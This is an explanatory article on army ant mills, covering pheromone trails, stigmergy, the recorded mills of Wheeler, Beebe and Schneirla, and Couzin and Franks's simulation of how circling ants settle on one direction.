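# Ant mills: collective behavior that keeps going without a goal

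## What is an ant mill?

An ant mill, popularly called a "death spiral", is a closed circle of army ants in which each ant follows the ants and the scent trail in front of it. Because the trail joins up with its own beginning, the ants can keep circling for a day or more while many of them die. Army ants, which hunt in large groups and move their nest often, can form a mill when some of them lose contact with the rest of their colony. According to *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* (Couzin and Franks, 2002), this happens when a moderate number of ants end up in a confined area away from the colony, either in a laboratory or in the forest during exceptionally severe rain.

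Biologists use the word "mill" for any group of animals moving round a closed path. T. C. Schneirla, an American researcher who studied army ants for almost his whole career, wrote the main scientific paper on ant mills, *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (1944). In it, he compared them with the circular trails of processionary caterpillars and the milling of fish in schools.

An ant mill looks like a band of dark ants, most of them a little under a centimeter long, running in a circle over the same patch of ground. The ants may run in both directions at first, but then they all go the same way. Couzin and Franks note that nobody has observed stable two-way traffic in a mill. At their ordinary trail speed of about 13 centimeters a second, the ants would take about eight seconds to lap a ring one meter around. Couzin told Science News' *Ant Traffic Flow* that the feet of a dense hunting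 swarm make an audible rustle, and a large mill on dry leaves would presumably sound similar. No ant would look lost, because over any few centimeters of the circle each one is moving as army ants normally do.

### How army ants live

The best-studied army ant is *Eciton burchellii* (spelled *burchelli* in older papers), which lives in humid lowland forest from Brazil and Peru to southern Mexico. A colony may have half a million workers or more. The workers are nearly blind and find their way by smell and touch.

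The colony has no permanent nest. It spends the night in a bivouac, a temporary nest that the workers form from their own bodies. Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson describe it in their 1990 textbook on ants (the army ant chapter is on AntWiki as *The Ants Chapter 16*). Between 150,000 and 700,000 workers use the claws on their feet to hook their legs and bodies together in layers, forming a solid mass up to a meter across with the queen and the young inside.

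The colony's daily hunt, called a raid, begins at dawn, when the bivouac breaks up into a churning heap of ants on the ground. A column pushes out from the heap along the path of least resistance, at up to 20 meters an hour. No ant leads it. Workers that find themselves at the front advance a few centimeters and then turn back into the crowd, and the ants behind them go a little farther before they turn back too. The big, light-colored soldiers walk along the edges of the column because they cannot keep their footing in the crush. Their job is almost entirely defense, and they have little control over the other ants, though the naturalist Thomas Belt thought they were officers directing the march.

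In *E. burchellii* the front then widens into a swarm. Schneirla described one as a rectangle of many tens of thousands of ants, 15 meters or more across and one to two meters deep, moving broadside through the forest. It stays within about 15 degrees of its course because ants keep arriving from behind and pressing it forward. The swarm catches mostly spiders, scorpions, roaches, grasshoppers and the young of other ants.

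Columns of ants carry the prey from the swarm back to the bivouac along a trail that can be more than 100 meters long. Early in the day nearly all the ants on the trail are heading out, but traffic becomes two-way as ants return with food. Couzin and Franks put the load at more than 3,000 prey items an hour. When they filmed a stretch of trail in Panama, they found the returning ants mostly in the middle and the outgoing ants on both sides.

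The colony also moves to a new site every evening for two or three weeks at a time, then stays at one site for two or three weeks before the moves begin again. Around dusk on a moving day, the workers stop carrying food into the old bivouac and start carrying it out, together with the larvae, along scented trails to the new site. The queen usually makes the journey between eight and ten at night, and the move is mostly over by midnight. Because yesterday's nest site may be empty, a stray worker needs to find the colony itself, which it does by following a trail or a crowd of other ants.

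Army ants also depend heavily on the group. According to AntWiki, workers of the best-known groups move only with other ants and run just a short distance past the edge of the swarm before turning back. Most other ants are less dependent on the group, and many species send out single scouts to look for food.

### Trails that strengthen and fade

A trail pheromone makes all this possible. Ants lay this chemical on the ground as they walk, and other ants follow it. Army ants release it from the tip of the abdomen. In Couzin and Franks's computer model, an ant compares the scent at its two antennae and turns toward the stronger side, so it can stay on the trail without knowing where the trail goes.

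Suppose an ant finds a dead grasshopper and walks home, leaving a thin line of scent. Most ants that cross the line miss it, but a few turn and follow it to the grasshopper. They walk back along the same line and add their own scent. The stronger scent leads more ants to follow the line, and they add more scent in turn. The trail grows through positive feedback, a process whose result strengthens its own cause.

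Meanwhile, the scent evaporates. This fading of a trace over time is called decay, and it works against the feedback. As long as some grasshopper is left, passing ants replace the scent faster than it disappears. Once the last piece is gone, ants that reach the spot have nothing to carry, so fewer ants use the trail and the scent fades until ants can't detect it, without any ant having to decide to close the trail.

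Whether a trail lasts depends on how often ants pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scent mark lasts ten minutes. The trail persists if an ant passes every minute, but if one passes only every fifteen minutes, each mark vanishes before the next ant arrives and no trail forms. Theraulaz and Bonabeau use this in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* to explain why colonies of some species exploit the nearest of several food sources. On a long route, the scent can fade completely between ants, and the trail disappears. A short route gets enough traffic to keep its trail, so the colony settles on the nearest source without any ant comparing distances.

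A colony can also get stuck with a poor route. *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails*, a study of leaf-cutting ants, notes that ants with a well-established trail seem unable to take up a shortcut. A few workers might wander onto the shorter path, but their scent marks are too faint to draw others away from a trail that thousands have marked.

In both cases the strength of the scent reflects traffic, which is only a rough sign of food. In the grasshopper example traffic follows the food supply, because ants stop coming when the food runs out. The connection is looser in army ants, whose workers lay scent as they run onto new ground, before they have caught anything. Both outgoing and returning ants mark the trail, although researchers think the returning ones leave more scent. So every ant that walks along an army ant trail helps maintain it, whether or not the trail is useful.

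### Following a trace and following a body

In 1959, the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this way of coordinating "stigmergy", from the Greek for "goad" and "work". He coined the word to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest without a plan or a supervisor. Each bit of building changes the structure, and the change prompts the same termite or another to continue building. In the translation given in Holland and Melhuish's *Introduction to stigmergy*, the worker "does not direct his work, but is guided by it".

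Grassé was thinking of building when he described stigmergy. Holland and Melhuish point out that a drop of pheromone does the same job as a pellet of soil until it evaporates, and that biologists now include any change an animal makes to its surroundings. In this wider sense, stigmergy is coordination in which individuals respond to traces left by earlier activity. A trace is any mark in a shared environment that changes what later individuals do. Examples include scent on a forest floor, a price that a shop posts, and a file that one AI agent leaves for another. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and observes the results.

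An ant on a trail is usually running in a crowd, so it can respond directly to the ants around it as well as to traces. These two responses are different but easy to confuse, because the ant usually does both at once.

Scent alone can guide a queen to a new bivouac. She normally travels inside a mob of workers who jostle her and climb on her back, but she can still follow the trail if someone takes them away. Workers can also mill without a trail, as they do when a mass of them is tipped onto a clean, flat surface. Hölldobler and Wilson explain this by the ants' reluctance to leave the group. Each ant moves forward and inward with the crowd, never outward, so the whole mass turns. If the ants mark the surface as they run, they soon lay a trail, and after a few laps it would be hard to tell whether an ant was following the scent or the crowd.

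Chadab and Rettenmeyer (1975), in *Mass recruitment by army ants*, found that a single army ant can recruit scores of others to prey by laying a chemical trail and making brief contact with workers on the raid column. The recruits then attract more ants, and this positive feedback is faster than in other ants.

A scent mark can steer an ant that arrives after the ant that made it has left, but an ant's body affects others only while it is there and very close. Couzin and Franks estimated from their film that army ants react to each other at about 1.2 centimeters, or one and a half body lengths, by touch or perhaps by smell. In their model, an ant turns away from another ant that comes too close, and it responds to the scent only when no other ant is in the way. "Following the ant in front" therefore loosely describes what a mill looks like but doesn't explain it.

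It also means that a mill is only partly stigmergy. The scent on the ground fits the definition, but the pushing and touching between neighbors does not, since it leaves no mark. Determining how much each contributes would require experiments or models.

### Why the circle is a puzzle

An ant that follows the scent trail and stays with the others will reach prey or the bivouac on nearly every day of its life. These habits allow a colony of half a million nearly blind ants to hunt and move its nest. But in ants cut off from the colony, the same habits produce a circle that leads to neither food nor the nest.

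No single ant can tell that the path is a loop. The scent ahead is fresh because other ants have just walked there, and the ants on all sides are going the same way. On an ordinary trail these are signs that the colony is close and busy, and in a mill they are just as strong, or stronger. The shape of the whole path is different, but an ant that senses only about a centimeter of its surroundings cannot perceive it. To recognize the loop and leave it, an ant would have to remember the route or sense independently where the bivouac is, and then act on that instead of following the trail and the crowd.

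How an ant mill ends is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Hölldobler and Wilson write that the ants circle "until all the ants are dead". The biologist Frédéric Delsuc, in a passage reprinted in the New Statesman, writes that they run "until they all die from exhaustion", citing Schneirla's 1971 book. Neither statement includes a duration or a count of the dead. Both are passing summaries in works about something else, and showing that they hold for mills in general would require observers to have watched several mills until the last ant died. One well-known mill, which the naturalist William Beebe described in 1921, broke up while some of its ants were still walking. The claim may be true of some mills, perhaps those on a laboratory floor with no way out, but it needs checking against the records.

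## What have observers of ant mills actually seen?

Three cases make up most of the written record on army ant mills. William Morton Wheeler, an American ant specialist, saw one among captive ants in his laboratory. The naturalist William Beebe found a very large mill at a research station in British Guiana (now Guyana) and described it in 1921. In 1944, Schneirla published his case from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Each watched a different species, and only Beebe and Schneirla saw ants mill in the open.

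### Wheeler's captive ants

Wheeler kept colonies of a Texan army ant, *Eciton schmitti*, at the University of Texas in Austin. The section on circular columns in Schneirla's 1944 paper has a separate heading for "Wheeler's laboratory case" in this species.

Wheeler's early work on *Eciton schmitti* is easy to miss because he first published it under the wrong name. *The Female Of Eciton Sumichrasti Norton* (Wheeler, 1900) includes notes on the habits of Texan army ants. The Italian specialist Carlo Emery then examined the specimens and identified them as *E. schmitti*. Wheeler and Long (1901) reported the correction in a footnote to *The Males of Some Texan Ecitons*.

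Wheeler and Long also describe how such a colony lived in captivity. In October 1900, Wheeler and two companions lifted a large flat stone a few miles from Austin and found a colony with at least a hundred winged males. They carried much of it home in a canvas bag and kept it in a glass jar, then in an artificial nest on a platform surrounded by a moat. The ants hung in a quiet cluster all morning, woke between one and two in the afternoon, and were busiest between five and seven. Toward evening they left the nest and moved about the platform in files. Small beetles that lived with the colony sometimes went with them and often ran off the edge and drowned.

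Wheeler and Long mention no circling in this colony, although the workers kept up their daily routine for some weeks on a platform that seems well suited to producing a mill. A file of ants there can't go far before it meets water, and if it keeps turning back, it will sooner or later run into its own trail. Confinement may therefore not be enough to start a mill. This evidence is weak, since the paper is mostly about the anatomy of the males, and Wheeler and Long might have left out a brief episode of circling.

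### Beebe's mill at Kartabo

Beebe ran a tropical research station for the New York Zoological Society at Kartabo, where the Cuyuni and Mazaruni rivers meet. He describes the mill in the last few pages of *Edge of the Jungle* (Beebe, 1921), a collection of essays first published in magazines. He uses dramatic phrases such as "insane circle" and "Spirit of the Army", but he also measured the loop, timed the ants and noted what they carried.

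The episode began when army ants formed a bivouac near the door of the station's outhouse. Ants had nested in exactly the same place eighteen months earlier, and Beebe thought this was the same colony. His appendix identifies the earlier ants as *Eciton burchelli*, so the ants in the mill were probably that species too. The people at the station broke up the bivouac and killed about three-quarters of the colony with chemicals.

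The survivors went on hunting. Late that afternoon they raided a wasp nest the size of a golf ball and carried off the young, while the 44 adult wasps sat on a nearby leaf. Late that night, by lantern light, Beebe saw the remaining ants wandering around the site with no common direction.

At six the next morning, Beebe was on his way to swim when he saw a broad column of ants at the foot of the laboratory steps, heading for the beach. He traced it back under the servants' quarters and through two clumps of bamboo to the outhouse. Later he followed it forward across the river sand, through dense undergrowth and a hollow log, up the bank and through light forest, and arrived at the outhouse again. The two ends of the column met on a fallen log a few feet from the old nest site, and he checked several times before he believed it.

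Nobody saw the loop close, but it must have happened between Beebe's visit with the lantern and six in the morning, after people had destroyed the nest and most of the workers. Beebe does not mention the queen. In AntWiki's chapter, Hölldobler and Wilson write that for most of the year she holds the colony together because the workers gather around her. The chemicals may have killed her and left the survivors with nothing to gather around, but this is only a guess.

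#### A move to a new nest that led back to the old one

The loop was an irregular path, 1,200 feet (366 meters) around, through a yard, a beach and a patch of forest. It was so large that a person at the laboratory steps would have seen what looked like an ordinary column of army ants, rather than the small, neat wheel that the phrase "death spiral" suggests.

The column was six ants wide in many places. Beebe did not estimate the number of ants. If the colony was within the size range that Hölldobler and Wilson give for *E. burchellii*, a quarter of it would have been about 40,000 to 175,000 workers. Spread along 366 meters, that is roughly one to five ants per centimeter, which fits the width Beebe saw.

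Most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, and many had food, including the young wasps from the day before. Army ants carry their brood and food when they move to a new nest. Wheeler and Long describe a colony of *E. schmitti* in Galveston that left its home under a doorstep at twilight and took its store of dead beetles along.

The colony's insect guests had also joined the march. Beebe's party collected five species of rove beetle from the column, along with a tiny wasp and several small flies. A fat brown beetle kept stopping to rest, almost standing on its head, and then ran on for another yard. Its stops did not break the column because the ants behind climbed over it.

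So the ants were probably moving to a new nest site, and nearly everything about the march was normal except its route and length. According to Hölldobler and Wilson, an *E. burchellii* colony travels at most 100 to 200 meters in a day and has usually finished moving by midnight. A single lap of Beebe's mill exceeded that distance, and the ants were still walking at midnight on the day he found them.

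Around noon that day, heavy rain fell for an hour. The column thinned until it almost disappeared. When the sun came out, the lines joined up again and the ants continued around the same loop. Beebe doesn't report where they went during the rain. They may have sheltered close to the path and gone back to whatever scent was left, or enough of them may have kept walking to guide the others.

#### How long did a lap take?

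Beebe timed the ants carrying loads and found that they averaged 2 to 2¾ inches a second. From this he concluded that an ant would need about two and a half hours to complete the circuit. That figure does not follow from his measurements, but later accounts repeat it, including Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015).

At 2 inches a second, an ant would cover a 1,200-foot loop in two hours. At 2¾ inches a second, it would take just under an hour and a half. To take two and a half hours, the ants would have had to average 1.6 inches a second, which is slower than the slowest speed Beebe gives. He also writes of the ants' speed as two and a half inches a second, so he may have confused the two numbers.

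In the same passage, Beebe guessed that each ant had gone round "perhaps fifteen times", which fits the shorter lap time from his measurements better than the two and a half hours he gave. At an hour and a half to two hours a lap, fifteen laps take about 22 to 30 hours, so ants that started early on the first morning would finish some time on the second. At two and a half hours a lap, they would take more than 37 hours and finish on the evening of the second day. This isn't proof, because Beebe doesn't say what time the mill broke up.

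Even by the corrected figure, the ants walked at only 5 to 7 centimeters a second. This is about half the ordinary trail speed that Couzin and Franks give, perhaps because most of the ants were carrying loads over rough ground. If some of them completed fifteen laps, they walked about five and a half kilometers, more than 25 times the longest distance the colony would normally move in a day.

#### How the mill broke up

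By the second morning, many ants had weakened and dropped their loads along the path, and the whole column had slowed. Fewer and fewer ants came past, and the column shrank to a single line.

Then an exhausted ant strayed from the loop on the beach, and the line behind it fell into confusion. Several ants followed the stray instead of the path back to the outhouse. More followed, until what was left of the column had moved down the beach and into the forest. Beebe did not know what happened to these ants afterward, but he wondered whether they would die in scattered groups or come together as a new colony.

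The stray ant was worn out and left the path, and the ants behind it followed, as they had all along. Nothing in Beebe's account suggests that the stray ant had detected the loop or found a better route. Beebe writes that the others followed its scent, but he could see only that they went the same way. The ants were close together, so they may have been following its body. The timing probably mattered. When the column was six ants wide, the others would have carried on past one ant that wandered off, but in a single line the next ant had little else to follow.

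Beebe also claims that until then no ant had turned aside from the loop by even the width of its body. He can't have known this, because he and his companions watched from a few vantage points on a path 366 meters long, much of it under bushes or inside a log. Ants could have left unnoticed at many places, and some of those that stopped coming past may have done so.

### Schneirla's mill on Barro Colorado Island

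Schneirla did most of his army ant research on Barro Colorado Island. He called the species in his mill *Eciton praedator*. Rettenmeyer (1961), in *Arthropods Associated with Neotropical Army Ants*, uses its present name, *Labidus praedator*. The species is a common swarm raider on the island. Hölldobler and Wilson note that birds follow its raids, and those of *E. burchellii*, to catch the insects the ants flush out.

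Specialists have also renamed Wheeler's ant *Neivamyrmex nigrescens*, so the ants in the three recorded mills now belong to three genera. Hölldobler and Wilson treat all three as close relatives within one group of American army ants. Milling is therefore not peculiar to *E. burchellii*, although most descriptions of ant mills refer to that species.

Schneirla devoted a 26-page paper to the case and called it "unique" in the title. He may have meant that a lasting mill in the open was exceptional, but not that nobody had seen army ants mill before, because the paper also includes Wheeler's case. Schneirla had been studying army ants in the field for more than ten years, so "unique" would be a strange choice if mills were common around the island.

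He treated the start of the mill and its persistence as separate problems, discussing its "probable initiation" in one section and the "persistent circular column" in another. The distinction is useful because an accident that closes a loop can be over in minutes, while the ants go on circling for hours. The word "probable" suggests that he inferred afterward how the mill began and did not see it happen.

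Schneirla explains the mill as a result of ordinary trail following, which requires no special instinct to circle. His paper begins with the chemical trails that army ants use in raids and how individual ants come to follow trails as they develop. It then connects circular columns with "stereotypy", the tendency to repeat a behavior in the same form regardless of the result.

Later authors say rain usually triggers mills in the forest by cutting ants off from their colony. A downpour could do this by washing the scent from part of a trail, so that ants beyond the gap can't follow it back. The next step might be the one Discover Wildlife describes, in which many hundreds of ants lose touch with the main route and double back on themselves.

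Rain played a different part in Beebe's mill. The loop had already formed when the noon storm came and nearly ended it. In both explanations, ants lost contact with their colony, because of rain in one and people using chemicals in the other. But "cut off from the colony" describes Beebe's ants only loosely. They were all that remained of the colony and had its young with them, though they had lost the nest and most of the other workers.

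### Was Beebe first, and do all the ants die?

Wheeler described an ant mill in captive *E. schmitti* in papers from 1900 and 1901, about twenty years before Beebe's *Edge of the Jungle*, though popular accounts often credit Beebe with the first description. Beebe's account is the older of the two field cases, and he may have been the first to describe a mill in the wild. Confirming that would take a search through nineteenth-century travel writing and natural history, because naturalists were writing about army ants from the 1830s on, and one of them could have seen a circle without naming it.

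Ants in a mill do not always walk until they die, although this is the other common claim. Beebe saw the cycle break, and some of his ants left the loop alive without human help. The Futility Closet article that quotes his description nevertheless says there is "no way to break the cycle".

The number of ants that had died by then is much less clear than the term "death spiral" implies. Beebe describes weak, slow and half-dead ants, fewer and fewer passing by, and a path littered with dropped loads, but he doesn't mention a single dead ant on it. Some of the missing ants had surely died or were dying, while others may have stopped to rest under the leaves or wandered off. Beebe counted neither the ants in the column nor any bodies, so nobody can work out a death rate. The only large loss he puts a figure on, three-quarters of the colony, was caused by people using chemicals before the mill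 formed.

The survivors may have died soon after leaving the loop. They had walked for more than a day and dropped much of their brood. If they had also lost their queen, the colony would have died out, because workers can't replace her. A mill can thus destroy a colony, or finish off a damaged one, without killing every ant on the circle. Hölldobler and Wilson's statement that all the ants die isn't true in general, because some ants left the loop alive in the field case with the fullest published account.

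### What two field cases can't settle

There are too few records to say how often mills form. Both field cases come from places where biologists lived and worked. Beebe found his because it ran past his front steps, and nobody would have seen it if it had formed a few kilometers away.

Long-lasting mills are also more likely to be reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred mills form in a forest in a year, and that 95 break up within ten minutes while the other five last a day. The short ones would add up to less than 16 hours of milling and the long ones to 120. Someone who came across a mill at a random moment would have about an 88 percent chance of finding a long one, and would be much more likely to write about it. Readers of the reports would conclude that mills usually last a day, even though 95 percent broke up within ten minutes. The real proportions could be quite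 different, but long-lasting mills would still be overrepresented in the reports.

Size is just as uncertain. Beebe's loop was 366 meters long because it followed a route the ants had taken through the forest, whereas ants tipped onto a flat surface circle in a compact mass. These may not be the same process. In a column as long as Beebe's, each ant touches only a tiny part of the group, and the scent on the ground has to keep ants on the path where there are few of them. In a small, crowded disk, pushing and touching might be enough. Biologists call both mills, but a finding about one may not apply to the other.

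The biggest gap in these observations is how a mill begins. Beebe arrived after the loop had closed, and Schneirla could give only a probable account of how his mill had started. Neither recorded the moment when ants running in several directions began to circle in the same direction.

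## How do hundreds of ants come to circle in one direction?

Ants in a mill switch from running in both directions to running in one without a leader directing them. Couzin and Franks reproduced this change in a computer simulation in which each ant followed a few rules for steering by scent and reacting to ants it ran into.

### How one ant stays on a trail

When an ant turns toward the antenna that picks up more scent, it gets closer to the middle of the trail. If it overshoots, the scent becomes stronger on the other side and it turns back.

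Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, measured this kind of steering. They let Argentine ants explore an empty arena, estimated how much pheromone lay at each point, and compared this with the ants' turns. The angle of a turn depended on the difference between the two sides as a share of the total:

$$\text{turning angle} \propto \frac{L-R}{L+R}$$

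Here $L$ and $R$ are the amounts of scent on the left and right. An ant with 6 units on the left and 4 on the right turns as sharply as one with 60 and 40, so it can steer on both faint and strong trails.

An army ant can follow a curved scent trail with no other ants around. Topoff, Lawson and Richards (1972), in *Trail Following and Its Development in the Neotropical Army Ant Genus Eciton*, tested this on Barro Colorado Island. They extracted the scent of 300 workers in ether and ran the liquid onto filter paper spinning on a record player to draw a circle 63 centimeters around. Ants entered one at a time through a short tunnel that pointed them along the circle. Some followed the scent for the full 58 centimeters that the experimenters measured, just short of a lap. Young workers followed it about as well as mature ones, but more slowly. The test was too short to show how many laps a lone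 ant would run.

An ant following a trail also strays from it about once a minute, according to an estimate used in *A one-dimensional model of trail propagation by army ants* (Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet, 1995). At that rate, a mill of 50 ants would lose almost one ant a second and could last only if most of the strays came back.

### The rules for a simulated ant

To get realistic numbers for their simulation, Couzin and Franks filmed an 11-centimeter stretch of an *E. burchellii* raid trail in Soberanía National Park, Panama. They recorded each ant's position 50 times a second. Their data cover 113 encounters, each between an ant leaving the nest and one returning to it. All 226 ants were medium-sized workers, which make up about three-quarters of the ants in a raid.

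| Property of a simulated ant | Value |
|---|---|
| Body length | 0.8 cm |
| Antennae | 0.4 cm long, each at 45° to the body |
| Radius of the zone around the body | 0.4 cm |
| Reach of the zone ahead | 1.2 cm |
| Preferred speed | 13 cm per second |
| Minimum speed | 2 cm per second |
| Acceleration and braking | 50 cm per second, each second |
| Fastest turn toward scent | 500° per second |

The simulation advances in steps of 0.02 seconds. At each step, an ant avoids any nearby ants or, if there are none, responds to the scent.

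**Avoidance.** An ant turns away from any ant inside the small circle around its body or inside a wedge-shaped zone ahead of it. The direction in which it tries to turn is

$$\mathbf{d}_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\mathbf{c}_i-\mathbf{c}_j}{|\mathbf{c}_i-\mathbf{c}_j|}$$

where $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the ant's own position and $\mathbf{c}_j$ is the position of a neighbor in one of the zones. Each term is an arrow of length one that points straight away from one neighbor, and adding the arrows gives a direction away from all of them together. The ant turns toward this direction no faster than its avoidance turning rate, $\theta_a$. If $\theta_a$ is 1,000 degrees per second, the ant can turn 20 degrees in one step. It also brakes.

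**Scent.** The trail is a straight ridge of pheromone, strongest along the middle. At a distance $r$ from the middle, the concentration is

$$C(r,t)=\frac{Q}{2\pi Dt}\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{4Dt}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the amount of pheromone, $t$ is the time since ants laid it, and $D$ is the rate at which it spreads, 0.01 square centimeters per second. For the mill simulation, Couzin and Franks froze the ridge as it would be after 300 seconds. The scent is then half as strong at 2.9 centimeters from the middle as it is in the middle.

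**Response.** The formula for the signal from each antenna is

$$S(C)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(100\,\frac{C}{C_{\max}}\right)$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the concentration that saturates the antenna. The signal rises quickly at first and then flattens out. If the scent doubles from 1 to 2 percent of the saturating concentration, the signal goes from 0.50 to 0.70. If it doubles from 50 to 100 percent, the signal barely moves, from 0.987 to 0.994. An ant on a very strong trail therefore has trouble detecting which side is stronger.

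The simulation adds random error to the signal from each antenna, and the ant turns toward the side with the higher result. It also adds a second random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), to the direction the ant ends up facing.

When Couzin and Franks tested these rules on one simulated ant at a time, the ant followed trails of medium strength the farthest, as real ants had in laboratory studies. On a weak, narrow trail, any mistake can take the ant out of the scent. On a very strong trail, the scent is so even across the middle that errors can turn the ant sideways. Its two antennae are then equally far from the middle and pick up the same amount of scent, so it gets no signal to turn back and may walk off the trail.

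The simulated ants also weaved from side to side, although no rule made them do so. Near the middle of the trail, both antennae detect nearly the same amount of scent, so errors send the ant off course. Farther out, the difference is larger and the ant turns back. Real ants of many species weave too, but *A Magnetic-like Model for Chemotactic Navigation in Ants* (2025) notes that the mechanism is not fully understood. Some army ants weave very little. Couzin and Franks think this is because these ants make unusually small errors in detecting scent, which would suit an ant that depends on the trail to stay with its swarm.

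### How a small majority takes over

Couzin and Franks simulated a mill with 50 ants on a trail 50 centimeters long. An ant that ran off one end reappeared at the other, so the straight trail worked like a ring. The ants started at random positions, facing one way or the other. A lap at full speed would take about four seconds. After one second, ants were still running both ways. After a minute, they had settled on one direction, which varied randomly between runs.

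An ant running east can reverse direction when it meets others running west. It turns aside to avoid them, and when the way is clear it turns back toward the stronger scent. If it turned aside by less than 90 degrees, this returns it to its old course, but if it turned further, it rejoins the trail facing west. The trail smells the same in both directions, so the ant can't tell from the scent that it has reversed.

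The first majority arises by chance. If each ant's starting direction is like a coin toss, a group of 50 will typically have about six more ants facing one way than the other. Ants in the minority meet more oncoming traffic, and Couzin and Franks write that repeated head-on meetings force them to turn round. Each ant that turns joins the majority, which makes it harder for the remaining ants to keep going the other way. This positive feedback comes from the ants' physical encounters, without any change in the scent.

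Repeated meetings matter because they give the larger group an advantage. In a much simpler version of the process, suppose 30 ants run east and 20 run west. Each head-on meeting involves one ant from each side. If a single meeting could reverse either ant with equal probability, both sides would lose ants at the same rate, and the majority would grow only by luck. But suppose an ant reverses only when a second meeting follows soon after the first. A westbound ant has 30 oncoming ants it could meet next, while an eastbound ant has only 20. Reversals from west to east would therefore be one and a half times as common as reversals from east to west. With 45 ants running east and 5 running west, they would be nine times as common.

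Couzin and Franks measure the outcome with a number they call the flow, $F$. They add up the velocities of all the ants as arrows, so that opposite directions cancel, and scale the length of the result to lie between 0 and 1. If all the ants run along the trail at the same speed, this comes to

$$F=\frac{|n_{\text{east}}-n_{\text{west}}|}{N}$$

where $n_{\text{east}}$ and $n_{\text{west}}$ are the numbers of ants going each way and $N$ is the total. An even split gives 0, a split of 30 to 20 gives 0.2, and one-way traffic gives 1. Slow ants also reduce $F$, so a traffic jam scores badly even if every ant faces the same way.

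Couzin and Franks varied how fast ants turn to avoid each other and the angle of the zone ahead in which they detect others. They ran each combination 100 times and measured $F$ after 100 simulated seconds. $F$ was highest at intermediate values of both. Ants that turn too slowly need many collisions before they reverse, and they brake and block the trail in the meantime, while ants that turn very fast change direction at almost any contact, so their directions never become aligned. If the zone is too narrow, an ant fails to detect others in its way, and if it is too wide, the ant keeps dodging neighbors that it would probably have missed anyway. Couzin and Franks used an angle of 90 degrees for the rest of their work.

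The simulation matches real mills only qualitatively. Couzin and Franks relied on earlier observers' reports of the shift to one-way traffic, and they filmed a raid trail rather than a mill, so the minute that the simulated ants needed is not an estimate of how long real ants take. Beebe's ants were apparently moving to a new nest, so most were probably going the same way when their path closed, and they may not have needed to choose a direction.

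### Why raid trails keep two-way traffic

Army ants on a raid trail carry food home against the stream of ants leaving the nest, so head-on meetings don't always produce one-way traffic. These ants must therefore have something the simulated ants lack.

Couzin and Franks report that an army ant made to turn round on a raid trail soon goes back to its former direction, whether or not it touches other ants. They therefore gave half the simulated ants a preference for one direction and half a preference for the other. The strength of this preference is $\omega$, which is 0 when an ant has no preference, as in the mill simulation. At 1, an ant gives equal weight to its preferred direction and to what it senses nearby. Each group made the best progress in its own direction when $\omega$ was 1. With a stronger preference, the ants rarely gave way and held each other up in long collisions.

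The film also showed that ants leaving the nest turn aside more sharply than returning ants. When Couzin and Franks added this difference to their simulation, the returning ants took the middle of the trail and the outgoing ants ran along both edges, as on the real trail. They could check both the ants' positions and their turning angles against the film, which gives some reason to trust the avoidance rule.

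The simulation doesn't explain why ants in a mill would have no preferred direction. If half the ants strongly preferred going clockwise and half anticlockwise, a mill should be able to carry stable two-way traffic, which nobody has observed. On a raid trail, the preference might depend on information that is missing in a mill. According to Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet, the scent trail has no direction. Schneirla speculated that ants learn the way to the nest from contacts with others on the trail. But in the turning test, ants recovered their direction without contacts, which suggests that contacts aren't the only cue. Sunlight might help on a fairly straight trail, but it would probably help less in a mill, where an ant faces every compass direction on each lap.

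Not all ants yield to the majority. Workers of the black garden ant, a common species that isn't an army ant, tend to walk against the traffic when they join a one-way trail, according to *Ant Lasius niger joining one-way trails go against the flow*.

### A trail that is already closed

Couzin and Franks fixed the trail in advance, joined its ends mathematically, and kept its scent constant, with no evaporation. Their simulation therefore explains how ants on a closed trail come to share a direction, but not how the trail closes or why it lasts.

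In *A Model for Collective Dynamics in Ant Raids*, Ryan (2015) criticizes earlier simulations for supplying the scent or a preferred direction from the start. In Ryan's simulation, the ants lay the trail themselves, and the scent spreads and evaporates. But an ant that has found food knows where the nest is and heads straight for it. Ants in a mill seem to lack this knowledge, so the simulation fits a working raid better than a mill.

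Small mills form in *A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones* (2015), a simulation in which ants lay their own scent. The mills appear near the food, where the scent that should lead ants to it changes too gradually to be a good guide. Fresh patches of scent from other ants then easily mislead ants looking for food, which start following one another in a cluster. Some ants looking for the nest join in. The clusters later break up by chance or as the scent fades. Mills are much less likely near the nest, where the scent changes more steeply and guides ants better. The simulation is not specific to army ants, but it suggests one way a loop could form, when ants have poor information about where to go and strong scent from their neighbors.

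### Using a mill to measure running speed

In *The blind leading the blind in army ant raid patterns*, Franks, Gomez and colleagues (1991) used laboratory mills to study how the strength of a trail affects the speed of *E. burchellii* workers. Mills are convenient for this because the ants keep running over the same ground, even without prey or a nest.

They found that running speed follows an S-shaped curve as the trail's scent gets stronger. On a faint trail, a little more scent hardly changes the speed. Speed rises steeply in the middle range and levels off on a strong trail. Couzin and Franks gave their ants the same preferred speed at every scent strength. That is reasonable for a heavily used trail, where the curve is nearly flat, but less so for a new loop with little scent.

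Other ants may respond differently. Perna and colleagues found that scent had little effect on the speed of Argentine ants, although it affected their turns. This could be a difference between species, or the scent in their arena may not have varied over the range where speed changes most.

The speed measurements were part of a test of a wider theory about raids. Franks (1994) sums up the theory in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies* as "traffic attracts traffic". Each ant follows the strongest trail it can find, and ants returning with prey add scent that draws others toward food. When Franks and colleagues rearranged the prey in front of *E. burchellii* swarms, the raids took a form more typical of other army ants. The location of food can change the pattern of a raid, but ants circling on a bare laboratory floor find no prey to draw them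 off the loop.

### Do army ants mill because there are too few of them?

According to Science Frontiers' *Army ants* (1989), a digest of Franks's 1989 article in *American Scientist*, a hundred army ants on a flat surface will walk in circles until they die from exhaustion. A whole colony, by contrast, carries out organized raids and keeps its nest temperature constant to within a degree. During the 20 days it stays at one site, it sends out about 14 raids, each in a direction about 123 degrees from the last, which gives the prey in each area time to recover.

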